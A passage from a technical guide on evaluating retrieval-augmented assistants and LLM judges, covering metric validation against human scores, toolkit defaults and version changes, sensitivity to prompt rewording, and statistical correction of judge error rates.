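If the team had scored only version A, metric 1 would correlate perfectly with human judgement and metric 2 would have a correlation of zero. But metric 1 doesn't distinguish between the versions, while metric 2 ranks them correctly on every question. Metric 1 still has the higher correlation when all nine answers are pooled, at 0.71 against 0.61.

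The remedy is to have several systems answer the same questions and average the correlations within each question. Metric 2 then has an average correlation of 1.0. Metric 1 never varies within a question, so its correlation is undefined and it is no use for comparing versions.

The example also casts doubt on Brabant's conclusion that a single-system study can at least rule out metrics with poor correlations. Such a study would have ruled out metric 2. Real metrics are unlikely to be this extreme, but a team that wants to compare versions shouldn't discard a metric because it correlates poorly with human judgement on one system's answers.

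This doesn't have to mean more hand scoring. Three versions answering 32 questions produce 96 answers, as many as the employees at Orange scored. The versions should differ about as much as the ones the team expects to compare. If they are nearly identical, there will be little for people or metrics to rank.

### What the developers' own tests found

Es and colleagues tested the original Ragas metrics on a dataset they built themselves, WikiEval. They took 50 Wikipedia pages, had ChatGPT write a question about each, and produced a better and a worse version of the answer or the passage. Two people chose the better one, and the metric was right if it gave that one the higher score:

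| | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT giving a score from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT choosing between the two | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Splitting an answer into claims clearly helped with scoring faithfulness. Both answers in a pair addressed the same question, so a metric couldn't succeed just by detecting easy questions.

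But the pairs were easier to judge than the cases a shop has to worry about. To get a less faithful answer, Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer without the Wikipedia page. The pages covered events from 2022 onwards, after the model's training data ended, so it usually had to guess. Telling a guess from an answer based on the page is much easier than finding one invented promise in an otherwise faithful answer. The sample was also small, so the result of 0.70 has an interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.81.

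These results also don't cover everything a team installs today. The judge was GPT-3.5, and "context relevance" was the share of retrieved sentences needed to answer the question, which is different from both context precision and context recall.

*RAGXplain* (Cohen, Houri and colleagues, 2026) still cites the WikiEval figures in support of its own metrics, although these use different prompts. It also reports a check in which two people scored 100 answers. The metrics ranked the answers similarly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.95 for context recall and 0.65 for answer relevancy. However, the two people used the metrics' prompts as their rubric, so the check shows that the model applied the prompts much as a person would, but not that the prompts describe what users want. Each person also scored a different half of the answers, so the check can't show how far they would have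 agreed with each other.

Ru and colleagues ran a more realistic test of RAGChecker. They collected 280 pairs of answers, each from two different RAG systems responding to the same question, and two people rated how much better one answer was than the other. The correlations between these preferences and the differences in the metrics' scores were:

| Scorer | Correlation with overall preference |
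|---|---|
| A second person | 0.70 |
| RAGChecker | 0.62 |
| Ragas answer similarity | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.43 |
| BLEU | 0.35 |

This is closest to the decision a team faces when comparing two versions of a product. Answer similarity, which compares the answer with a reference, scored 0.48, the best of the Ragas metrics tested, so faithfulness scored lower. RAGChecker had the advantage of being tested by its own developers, but the Orange results point the same way without that advantage. Together, the two sets of results make a fairly good case for starting with a metric that checks claims against a reference answer, if the team has references.

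### Same name, different formula

Scores with the same name aren't interchangeable between toolkits. RAGChecker's context precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant. For the four passages in the earlier example, it gives 0.5, while the Ragas formula gives 0.75. Splunk's *Context Precision* weights each relevant passage by one divided by its position. Ragas also has a version that compares document identifiers and ignores their order, which would give 0.5 as well.

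"Context utilization" has had at least three meanings. An older edition of Ragas' *Context Recall* page used the name for a version of recall that needs no reference. In current Ragas, it means a version of precision that judges passages against the assistant's answer. In RAGChecker, it means the share of retrieved reference claims that appear in the answer.

The disagreement originates in the research, where Brehme and colleagues found seven ways of deciding whether a passage is relevant, including human labels, shared keywords and asking a language model.

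Documentation can also be wrong or misleading about whether a high score is good or bad. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* page describes faithfulness as the number of contradicting statements divided by the total. If the software did that, a perfectly faithful answer would score 0. The mistake is more likely to be in the text, but a team should score one good answer and one bad one before it sets an alert for low scores.

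### Defaults that change the score

The model that judges a metric can change even if the team's code doesn't. DeepEval's default judge for faithfulness is now GPT-5.4, but an older version of its page lists a preview version of GPT-4. The example code on the current page sets GPT-4.1 and a pass mark of 0.7, so a developer who copies it will use a different judge and pass mark for the same metric than one who relies on the defaults.

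DeepEval also has three modes, which a developer can set once for a whole installation. In the default mode, a language model extracts and checks the claims. In hybrid mode, the decision model Jev checks each claim instead. In the third mode, Jev reads the whole answer and replies to three questions:

- Do the passages support every claim? (weight 2)
- Is the answer free of contradictions? (weight 1)
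- How much of the answer do the passages support? (weight 1)

Suppose Jev scores the answer about accidental damage 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. The weighted average is (2 × 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/4, or 0.4, so the answer fails. The default mode could score the same answer 1.0 if it followed the rule about contradictions.

Even with a fixed prompt, different judge models give different scores. A Microsoft post by kaiqi (2026), *Evaluating AI Agents*, describes 100 runs of the ready-made metric Intent Resolution on the same input at temperature zero. The metric scores from 1 to 5 how well an agent identified and met a user's request. GPT-4.1 gave a 3 in 40 runs and a 4 in the other 60, so if the pass mark were 4, the same response would pass in some runs and fail in others. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 5 in 62 runs. The average score was 3.60 with GPT-4.1 and 4.58 with GPT-4.1-mini.

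### Changes between versions

Updates can change what a score means. The same post compares two versions of Intent Resolution with human verdicts:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 66.0% | 75.7% |
| Precision | 61.6% | 90.5% |
| Recall | 83.3% | 62.2% |

Version 2 agrees with people more often, but it is much stricter. If precision and recall refer to passes, version 2 would pass only about half as many of the same responses. A team that updated the metric and watched only the pass rate would think its agent had got worse.

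Ragas' *Migration from v0.1 to v0.2* warned users that the update would break their workflow. *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* describes a later update that replaces the main evaluation function, changes the form of the results and reorganises the prompts. The update also removes some metrics, including answer similarity, which did best of the Ragas metrics in the RAGChecker test. The guide directs users to semantic similarity instead. It lists 16 of about 37 core metrics as moved to the new system, with the rest to follow.

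Changes like these are normal for software under development, and when one causes a crash, the developer at least knows that something has changed. Changes to a judge or a prompt are more dangerous because the program keeps running and the scores still look normal.

### Missing scores and other languages

A metric that makes several model calls can fail at any of them. The judge model may return claims in the wrong format, or the call may time out. Suppose a metric scores 90 answers at an average of 0.90 and fails on another 10. The reported average is 0.90 if the software drops the failures and 0.81 if it counts them as zeros. Neither figure is right if the failures are mostly long answers, which may be better or worse than the rest.

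DeepEval's hybrid mode hides failed calls to Jev by having a language model make the decision instead, so one set of results can mix the verdicts of two judges. DeepEval also suggests rewriting the default prompts for smaller judges, which may not follow the instructions. Ragas v0.4 makes the judge return a fixed structure, which should prevent most formatting failures, though the verdict can still be wrong.

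Teams that work in other languages have less evidence to rely on. Dang and colleagues used a single prompt to have six models compare 300 answers from the Vietnamese chatbot with reference answers. The models recognised 94% to 98% of the correct answers but only 65% to 81% of the wrong ones. There were only about 30 wrong answers, and the study had no English comparison, so the language may not be the cause. The result is still a reason to test the false pass rate in the language that customers use. Ragas can translate its prompts, but each translation is a new prompt that needs its own test.

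### What toolkits do well

Toolkits are most useful for the work around the score, which a team that builds its own scripts has to write itself. Ragas v0.4 treats each evaluation as an experiment, with structured results that can be linked to the version of the code that produced them. DeepEval gives a reason for each score and can print the claims and verdicts behind it, so staff can see whether a low score came from a false promise or a badly extracted claim. Both toolkits can score one component at a time. Databricks lets teams run Ragas metrics on logged conversations, using a judge model they name in the code.

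Evaluation toolkits also make regression tests easy. The shop could save 200 questions and run the same metrics on them before each release. If a metric scores both the old and the new version 5 points too high, the difference between them is still right, so the metric doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms. But the comparison fails if the new version changes something that affects the metric's errors, such as answer length, so staff should read some of the answers whose scores changed most.

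### Before adopting a metric

1. **Write down the decision that the score will inform.** If the decision depends on whether customers get correct information, choose a metric that uses a reference answer, and get the references from staff or current policy.
2. **Read the formula and print the full prompt.** Note what the metric receives, since a judge can't check anything against a document it never sees.
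3. **Run a few answers with known faults.** For the shop, these should include the old leaflet, the promise about accidental damage, a correct "I don't know" and the right answer in different words.
4. **Set every default explicitly.** This covers the judge, embedding model, prompt, mode, temperature and pass mark. Save them with the toolkit's version number.
5. **Compare the metric with hand scores on at least three versions of the product.** Use the same questions for each version and calculate the correlations within each question. If the metric will block a release, also measure its false passes and false fails at the chosen pass mark.
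6. **Include a simple rival.** METEOR or a script that checks the duration costs almost nothing to run, and the toolkit's metric should beat it.
7. **Report how many answers have no score.** Look at those answers before deciding how to count them.
8. **Rescore saved answers before every update.** The answers haven't changed, so any shift beyond the normal variation between runs must come from the metric. If there is one, rescore the older results or start a new line on the chart.

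## Checking whether scores hold when the prompt is reworded

A customer might ask "How long is the warranty?", "How many years of cover do I get?" or "whats the guarantee period". If the shop's test set contains only the first, the assistant's score may depend on that wording. Rewording the judge's prompt might also change some verdicts. For example, an instruction to fail an answer that "promises cover that the reference does not mention" could be replaced with an equally valid one to fail an answer that "adds cover missing from the reference".

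Customers will word the same question in different ways, so if rewording it changes the assistant's answers, that is part of how the product behaves. If rewording the judge model's prompt changes its verdicts, the change is measurement error, because customers never see that prompt. To tell the two apart, a team has to reword one prompt while keeping the other fixed.

### Testing the assistant with reworded questions

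1. Take questions that have reference answers and write several variants of each, preferably based on real customer messages.
2. Have a person check that the reference answer is still right for every variant. "Am I still covered?" is a different question, because the answer depends on the purchase date.
3. Run the assistant on all the variants and score the answers with the same scorer and the same judge prompt.
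4. Run one variant again without changing it, to see how much the answers vary anyway.
5. For each question, count how many variants got a right answer.

The same steps work for rewording the assistant's instructions instead of the customer's question.

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions in five wordings:

| Questions | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all five wordings | 80 | 60 |
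| Right in three | 0 | 20 |
| Right in two | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong in all five | 20 | 0 |

Assistants A and B are both right 80% of the time, so an average would hide the difference between them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting three figures: the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, the average accuracy over wordings, and the share answered correctly in at least one wording. All three are 80% for assistant A, but they are 60%, 80% and 100% for assistant B.

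A single number can also summarise how much the wording matters. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then split the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Their brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both assistants. Assistant A's results never change within a question, so its brittleness is 0. For assistant B, 40 of the 100 questions have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the rest have none, which averages 0.096 across all 100. Its brittleness is therefore 0.096 / 0.16, or 60%.

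Assistant A is perfectly consistent but still answers 20 questions wrongly, however customers phrase them. This could easily happen at the shop, where the search step might always find the old leaflet. The assistant would then say "five years" to every wording and pass a consistency check.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case, from tests of 34 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. The published accuracies suggest that the negative correlation may come from weak models that choose the same option number every time. Six of the weakest models have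 almost identical scores on each of the six benchmarks, all between 22% and 27%, as would happen if all six always chose the same option number. They would then be very consistent but no better than guessing.

### How rigid scoring exaggerates the effect

Many studies report that small changes to a prompt greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this effect comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers), and required reply format. One required the model to write "I have chosen option" followed by its choice.

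They scored the results with an LLM judge that had the reference answer and with the usual rigid methods: option probabilities for multiple choice, word-level F1 for questions about stories, and an equivalence checker for mathematics.

With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The lowest figure is what guessing would achieve. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28 with rigid scoring and 0.005 with the judge. Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and calculated the average rank correlation between templates. The last column below comes from a separate check, in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates:

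| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions whose correctness never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
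| SimpleQA (short facts) | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The LLM judge made the rankings more stable everywhere except in mathematics, where they were already stable. This is good evidence that much of the apparent sensitivity to rewording came from scorers that missed right answers in an unexpected form. A script that handled equivalent answers properly did just as well, so some teams may not need an LLM judge.

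Hua and colleagues go further and conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. Their human labels don't support this. Over all six benchmarks, correctness stayed the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions. For the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, according to people who could recognise a right answer in any form. (In mathematics the templates also came with different worked examples, so the wording wasn't the only thing that changed.)

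Accuracy can stay steady even when individual answers change, because the changes mostly cancel out. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, 14% have unstable answers, as on ARC-Challenge, and that each of those has an independent 50% chance of being answered correctly under any given template. The standard deviation of the accuracy would be √(0.14 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 0.006, close to the 0.005 that Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma-2. A team comparing models can ignore variation of that size, but a customer may still get a wrong answer because of how they phrased the question.

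### Rewording the questions themselves

Lunardi and colleagues kept the template fixed and reworded the questions. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions across the original wording and the paraphrases. Most models were also less accurate on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording, five scored about the same and one scored lower.

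Rigid scoring is a less likely explanation. Only the model's most probable first token was scored, but every paraphrase required the same answer format, a number from 1 to 4. A bigger concern is that paraphrasing may have damaged some questions. GPT-4o mini was told to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", and one of the benchmarks, HellaSwag, consists of unfinished passages that the model must continue by choosing the right option. Completing the passage first could change which option fits. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may also have seen the original questions in training, which would have inflated the original scores.

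Rewording the prompts hardly changed the order of the models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and gaps that large are hard to reverse, so the result is reassuring mainly for anyone choosing between very different models.

Rewording can also lower the scores of more recent models. Romanou and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in tests on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured the drop from the original questions to the worst of several variants, which overstates the effect of a typical rewording. Even so, paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 percentage points and the six open models' scores by 0 to 1.2 points. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, dropped 5.7 points. Changes to individual words, such as typos and extra spaces, lowered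 every model's score by 6 to 10 points. The typos were severe, since each word had a 50% chance of being altered, but a shop should still include a few misspelled questions in its test.

Some of these losses may be scoring errors. The script accepted only answers inside a particular tag. Putting quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by up to 21.6 points, perhaps partly because the model left out the tag.

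### Choosing the best of several prompts

Teams also reword the assistant's instructions on purpose, test the versions and keep the one that scores best. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often the same prompt scores best. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU, and ran them on three small open models. They then repeated the comparison on five random subsets of the questions.

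With 200 questions per subset, prompts ranked fairly similarly across subsets, and average rank correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. But the prompt that won most often came first on only one to three of the five subsets. For Mistral on MMLU, a different prompt came first on each subset. The rankings changed mostly among prompts with nearly the same average score, while poor prompts reliably did badly. In Du and colleagues' results, MMLU was the more stable of the two benchmarks for only one of the three models, although they describe it as the more stable one.

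They propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound instead of the highest average:

lower bound = average score − *z* × *s* / √*K*

where *K* is the number of subsets, *s* is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores across them, and *z* sets how heavily to penalise variation. With *z* = 1, this led to a more accurate choice in 6 of 18 tests, a less accurate one in 4 and the same accuracy in 8. That is weak evidence for the method. If several prompts are nearly tied, it matters little which one the team picks, but the winner's score will be too high, because part of what made it win was luck. The team should score the winner again on fresh questions before reporting a result.

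### Testing the judge with reworded instructions

For the judge, the answers stay fixed and only the grading prompt changes. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, use a design that a product team can copy:

1. Write a second version of the judge prompt that asks for the same verdict with the same labels.
2. Judge each saved answer four times, twice with prompt A and twice with prompt B.
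3. Calculate how often prompt A agrees with its own repeat, and how often it agrees with prompt B.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second. The result is the change due to rewording, beyond the judge's ordinary variation.

If the shop's judge gives the same verdict on 196 of 200 answers (98%) when it repeats prompt A, and on 180 (90%) when it switches to prompt B, agreement falls by 8 percentage points.

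An answer must mean the same thing under both prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one prompt asked whether a response contained errors while others asked whether it was accurate. "Yes" to the first meant the opposite of "yes" to the others, so a judge that answered both kinds of question correctly appeared to contradict itself.

Agreement between the two prompts' verdicts doesn't mean that the verdicts are right. The scoring model could accept the same 15 bad answers under both prompts, so the team should still compare both sets of verdicts with the hand scores.

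Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks:

| Task | Verdict | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Whether a statement is accurate | Yes or no | −0.057 |
| Better of two chatbot answers | A or B | −0.045 |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | −0.034 |

Much of the difference comes from the scale. Merging the coherence scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) shrank the loss from 0.181 to 0.074. Most disagreements on the full scale were by a single point. Pass/fail verdicts therefore suit a team that wants stable results, but they can also hide a change, because the judge's confidence in a pass may fall without the label changing.

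A judge that often scores identical prompts differently can seem less sensitive to wording than it is. When Claude Haiku 4.5 scored coherence through a direct connection, its scores agreed 99.8% of the time when the same prompt was repeated and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded, a loss of 20.6 points. Inside an agent program that sent items in batches, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%, a loss of only 12.4 points, even though the judge was less reliable. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference when repeat agreement is below 90%. They also recommend testing a judge in the software where it will run.

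### The prompt lottery

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, October 2026) reports much larger effects. The study tested 33 pairings of a dataset and a type of judgement, each with five judge models and five versions of the judge prompt, for 825 conditions in total. It treated the five prompts as raters and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

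Running the same prompt five times gave a kappa of 0.89. When people scored answers using the reworded instructions, kappa was 0.80. Across the five judge prompts, it averaged 0.40 in the detailed results but 0.24 in the paper's text. The human baseline is also uncertain, because Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was only 0.63. Whichever figures are right, the judges were much less consistent than the people.

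Agreement depended on the task, averaging 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence, 0.47 for whether it was correct, and 0.28 for the general quality of a response on a scale from 1 to 10. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found only partial agreement in a smaller test of pairwise choices. Two judges ran two equivalent prompts 20 times on each of 10 questions, and the prompts produced the same majority preference on 8 questions for one judge and 7 for the other.

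Some of the rewordings by Subasic and colleagues may have changed the question. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but readable reply might pass the first and fail the second. People who rated whether the prompts asked for the same task gave them 76 out of 100, a high score that still allows for real differences. Nearly all the replies may also have been understandable, which would lower kappa.

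These points help explain why *JudgeSense* found milder effects. Its judges gave the same yes/no verdict about accuracy on an average of 91% of reworded prompts. Half of the statements were true, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8. A shop that asks whether an answer gives the right duration can reasonably expect agreement closer to this than to the result for general quality.

Correlation with human scores barely changed with the wording. On the three datasets where Subasic and colleagues could measure it, the correlation was 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 for the default prompt, and 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49 for the best of the five prompts. Prompts with similar correlations can still agree poorly with each other. A constant gap between two prompts' scores doesn't affect correlation, but a pass mark that worked with the lenient prompt will be too strict with the harsher one. Two prompts can also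 make different random mistakes at about the same rate, which leaves the correlation about the same but changes many individual verdicts.

### When a change of order is only a tie

A reworded judge prompt can also change which system ranks first. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under five judge prompts, using 100 answers per task. On SQuAD v2, a question-answering test, rank positions changed in 43% of comparisons between prompts. GPT-4o ranged from first to third and a Qwen model from first to fourth. On one dialogue task, the order was the same under all five prompts.

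Agreement between prompts suggests that judges are more reliable on questions with a right answer. Judgements of correctness on SQuAD were among the most consistent in the study, while the type of judgement used for the dialogue task was among the least. Judges probably seemed less reliable on SQuAD because the four models were almost equally good at it and further apart on dialogue. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't give the gaps between the models' scores.

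Rewording the judge prompt can reverse the ranking of two assistants with close scores, even when few verdicts change. Suppose assistant A passes 90 of 100 questions and assistant B passes 88. A new judge prompt changes five verdicts for each. A loses four passes and gains one, which leaves 87, and B loses two and gains three, which makes 89. B now ranks first, although 95% of the verdicts are the same. If B had started at 60, five changed verdicts for each could not have reversed the order.

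Published figures from Hua and colleagues show the same thing when the system's prompt changes. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 averaged 82.6% and Ministral 83.5%, and each varied by about one point across templates. The other two open models were further ahead. When two neighbours in a ranking of four swap places, the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.8. An average correlation of 0.92 is therefore about what would result if only Llama 3.1 and Ministral swapped places, in 40% of comparisons. Romanou and colleagues similarly found that a single type of change to the questions altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases, but one swap between models with nearly equal scores counts as a change in order.

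The team needs the size of the gap under each prompt, and its uncertainty, to tell a tie from a real reversal. If A leads B by 2 points with one prompt and trails by 2 with another, both within the margin of error, the test can't separate them. If A is clearly ahead with one prompt and clearly behind with another, the prompts are probably measuring different things. Someone should then read the answers whose verdicts changed and decide which prompt matches the rubric.

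### Combining verdicts from several prompts

Since different wordings produce partly different errors, combining their verdicts should remove some of them. Subasic and colleagues compared several ways of doing this by how well the result correlated with human scores:

| Dataset | Default prompt alone | Average of five prompts | Majority, dropping items without one | Majority, or the average if there is none |
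|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The study recommends the majority rule, which has the highest correlation on all three datasets. But this rule leaves out items on which no score gets more than half the votes, and those are likely to be the hardest. On graded scales, 41% of the study's items had no majority. The last column keeps every item, so it is the fair comparison with averaging. Its correlation is higher than averaging's only on Upheld, and even there the two reported confidence intervals are identical. Averaging is simpler and, on this evidence, about as good. For pass/fail verdicts, an odd number of prompts always produces a majority, so the rule leaves nothing out.

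Averaging five runs of one prompt at a temperature of 0.7 might help as much as averaging five wordings. The study kept the judge's temperature close to zero, where repeats of one prompt nearly always agree and averaging them would add little. At 0.7, repeats agreed with a kappa of only 0.39, about as low as the agreement between different prompts. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare repeated runs with reworded prompts at this temperature.

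Using five prompts takes five times as many calls as using one. To reduce this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority, and estimated that it would cut the average from five calls to about two. That estimate assumes the first verdict is good enough for every item. On graded scales, it was good enough for only 44% of items. Allowing for this and the classifier's published error rates, the average would be about three calls. A team could get much of the benefit by running extra prompts only when a verdict would block a release, and having staff review cases where the prompts disagree.

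### Whether the two findings conflict

Hua and colleagues recommend LLM judges as a cure for prompt sensitivity, and Subasic and colleagues find that LLM judges are sensitive to their prompts. Both can be right. Imagine that the shop tries three wordings of the assistant's instructions and scores each with two judge prompts:

| Assistant's instructions | Judge prompt 1 | Judge prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
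| Wording 1 | 82% | 74% |
| Wording 2 | 81% | 73% |
| Wording 3 | 83% | 75% |

Hua and colleagues compared scores within a column, where the judge prompt stays the same and scores vary by 2 points, while Subasic and colleagues compared scores across a row, where the judge prompt changes and scores differ by 8 points. A judge prompt that is too strict lowers every score in its column, so researchers can't detect the problem with only one judge prompt. Hua and colleagues also tried a second judge model and got nearly the same results, but they didn't reword the judge's instructions.

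The wording of a prompt has more influence when the judge has to decide how much an omission matters. Studies disagree about how far to trust a judge that has a reference answer, but their tasks also differ. In the study by Hua and colleagues, judges decided whether an answer matched the reference, and they agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.92. Subasic and colleagues also gave judges a reference, but asked for a score from 1 to 5 that combined correctness with completeness, and agreement between prompts averaged only 0.47.

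### How many variants to run and what to report

A dozen variants may be enough to estimate average accuracy. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than 100. A team can also keep adding variants until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out, as *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends for repeated runs. If the scores from five variants have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% margin of error for their average is about 3.7 points. With 12 variants and the same standard deviation, it is about 1.9 points. This calculation assumes that the variants are typical of what customers write, and five polite paraphrases from a language model may not be.

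The share of questions the assistant answers correctly in every wording can keep falling as the team adds variants. If the assistant has an independent 90% chance of answering each variant of a question correctly, it will get all five variants right 59% of the time and all twelve right 28% of the time. In practice, Lunardi and colleagues found that each added paraphrase lowered the share of questions with a single consistent answer. The team can compare two products on this figure only if it used the same number of variants for both.

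Two wordings of a judge's prompt are enough to reveal a serious problem, and five make sense when the result will decide between close competitors. Using more than five may add little. On the graded scales that Subasic and colleagues tested, 38% of items had a majority after three prompts and another 21% after five. Many of the remaining 41% may be borderline, and having a person score those works better than adding a sixth prompt.

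A report on either test should include:

- the full text of every variant, who checked that they ask for the same thing, and whether anyone dropped variants after seeing the scores
- the average score with the lowest and highest, instead of the score from the best variant
- for the assistant, the share of questions right in every wording and in at least one
- for the judge, agreement between prompts next to its agreement with itself on an unchanged prompt, and the false pass and false fail rates for each prompt
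- for a comparison of systems, the gap between them under each variant
- the number of items without a majority or a readable verdict, and how the team counted them

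## Correcting automated scores and reporting their uncertainty

A judge that passes 80% of the assistant's answers under every wording of its prompt can still be wrong about how many are good. The team can estimate the true share if it knows how often the judge passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones. To measure these error rates, it needs a random sample of answers that staff have scored by hand.

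### Working back from the error rates

*Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge accepts (1 minus the false fail rate), and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it rejects (1 minus the false pass rate). If θ is the true pass rate, the judge's passes are the good answers it accepts plus the bad answers it fails to reject:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

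Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The true pass rate is then 0.40/0.55, or 73%. To check this, suppose about 727 of 1,000 answers are good. The judge passes 691 of those and 109 of the 273 bad ones, for a total of 800, or 80%.

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models and point out that the direction of the bias depends on the system under test. The judge in this example overstates any true pass rate below 89% and understates any above it. It also shrinks real differences, so an improvement of 10 points shows up as 5.5.

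The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the inputs. An error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.8 points in the corrected rate when *J* is 0.55, and 10 points when *J* is 0.1.

### How lopsided a judge's errors can be

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments. Each model then judged whether the feedback from all 14 was valid. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and on that feedback most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. The team's summary, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, attributes these results to all 14 judges, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 83.8% of valid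 comments and rejected 53.5% of invalid ones.

Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, which made the judges look better than they were. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would classify about 91% of this feedback correctly, while a script that accepted everything would get about 92.5% right. The judge's *J*, the sum of its two rates minus 1, is 0.21. If only half of a new model's feedback were valid, this judge would still accept about 86% of it.

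Voting helped only a little. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, and rejecting a comment whenever four judges objected raised this to 30.9%. Jain and colleagues then fitted the equation above to all 196 pairings of a model and a judge, using hand labels for five models to estimate the judges' error rates. The largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule and 17.6 for the worst single judge. However, the labelled models had very similar shares of valid feedback. Guessing 93% for every model would have been within 2.4 points for five of the six, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a much weaker model.

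A judge can also be too strict, so a team shouldn't assume its own is too lenient. The 17.6-point error came from a judge that scored a model at 75.2% when the true figure was 92.8%.

### When error rates differ between systems

If the judge makes the same mistakes on two systems, correcting both scores changes the gap between them but not their order. If it makes different mistakes, the order can change. Suppose assistant A tends to invent promises that sound like policy, which the judge often accepts, while assistant B's errors are easier to spot:

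| | Judge's pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected | Corrected with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant A** | 80% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 73% | 73% |
| **Assistant B** | 78% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 80% | 69% |

B is better by 7 points, although the judge ranks A first. If a team hand-scored only A's answers and used the resulting error rates for both assistants, A's false lead would grow from 2 points to nearly 4.

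*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this problem in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judge's *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

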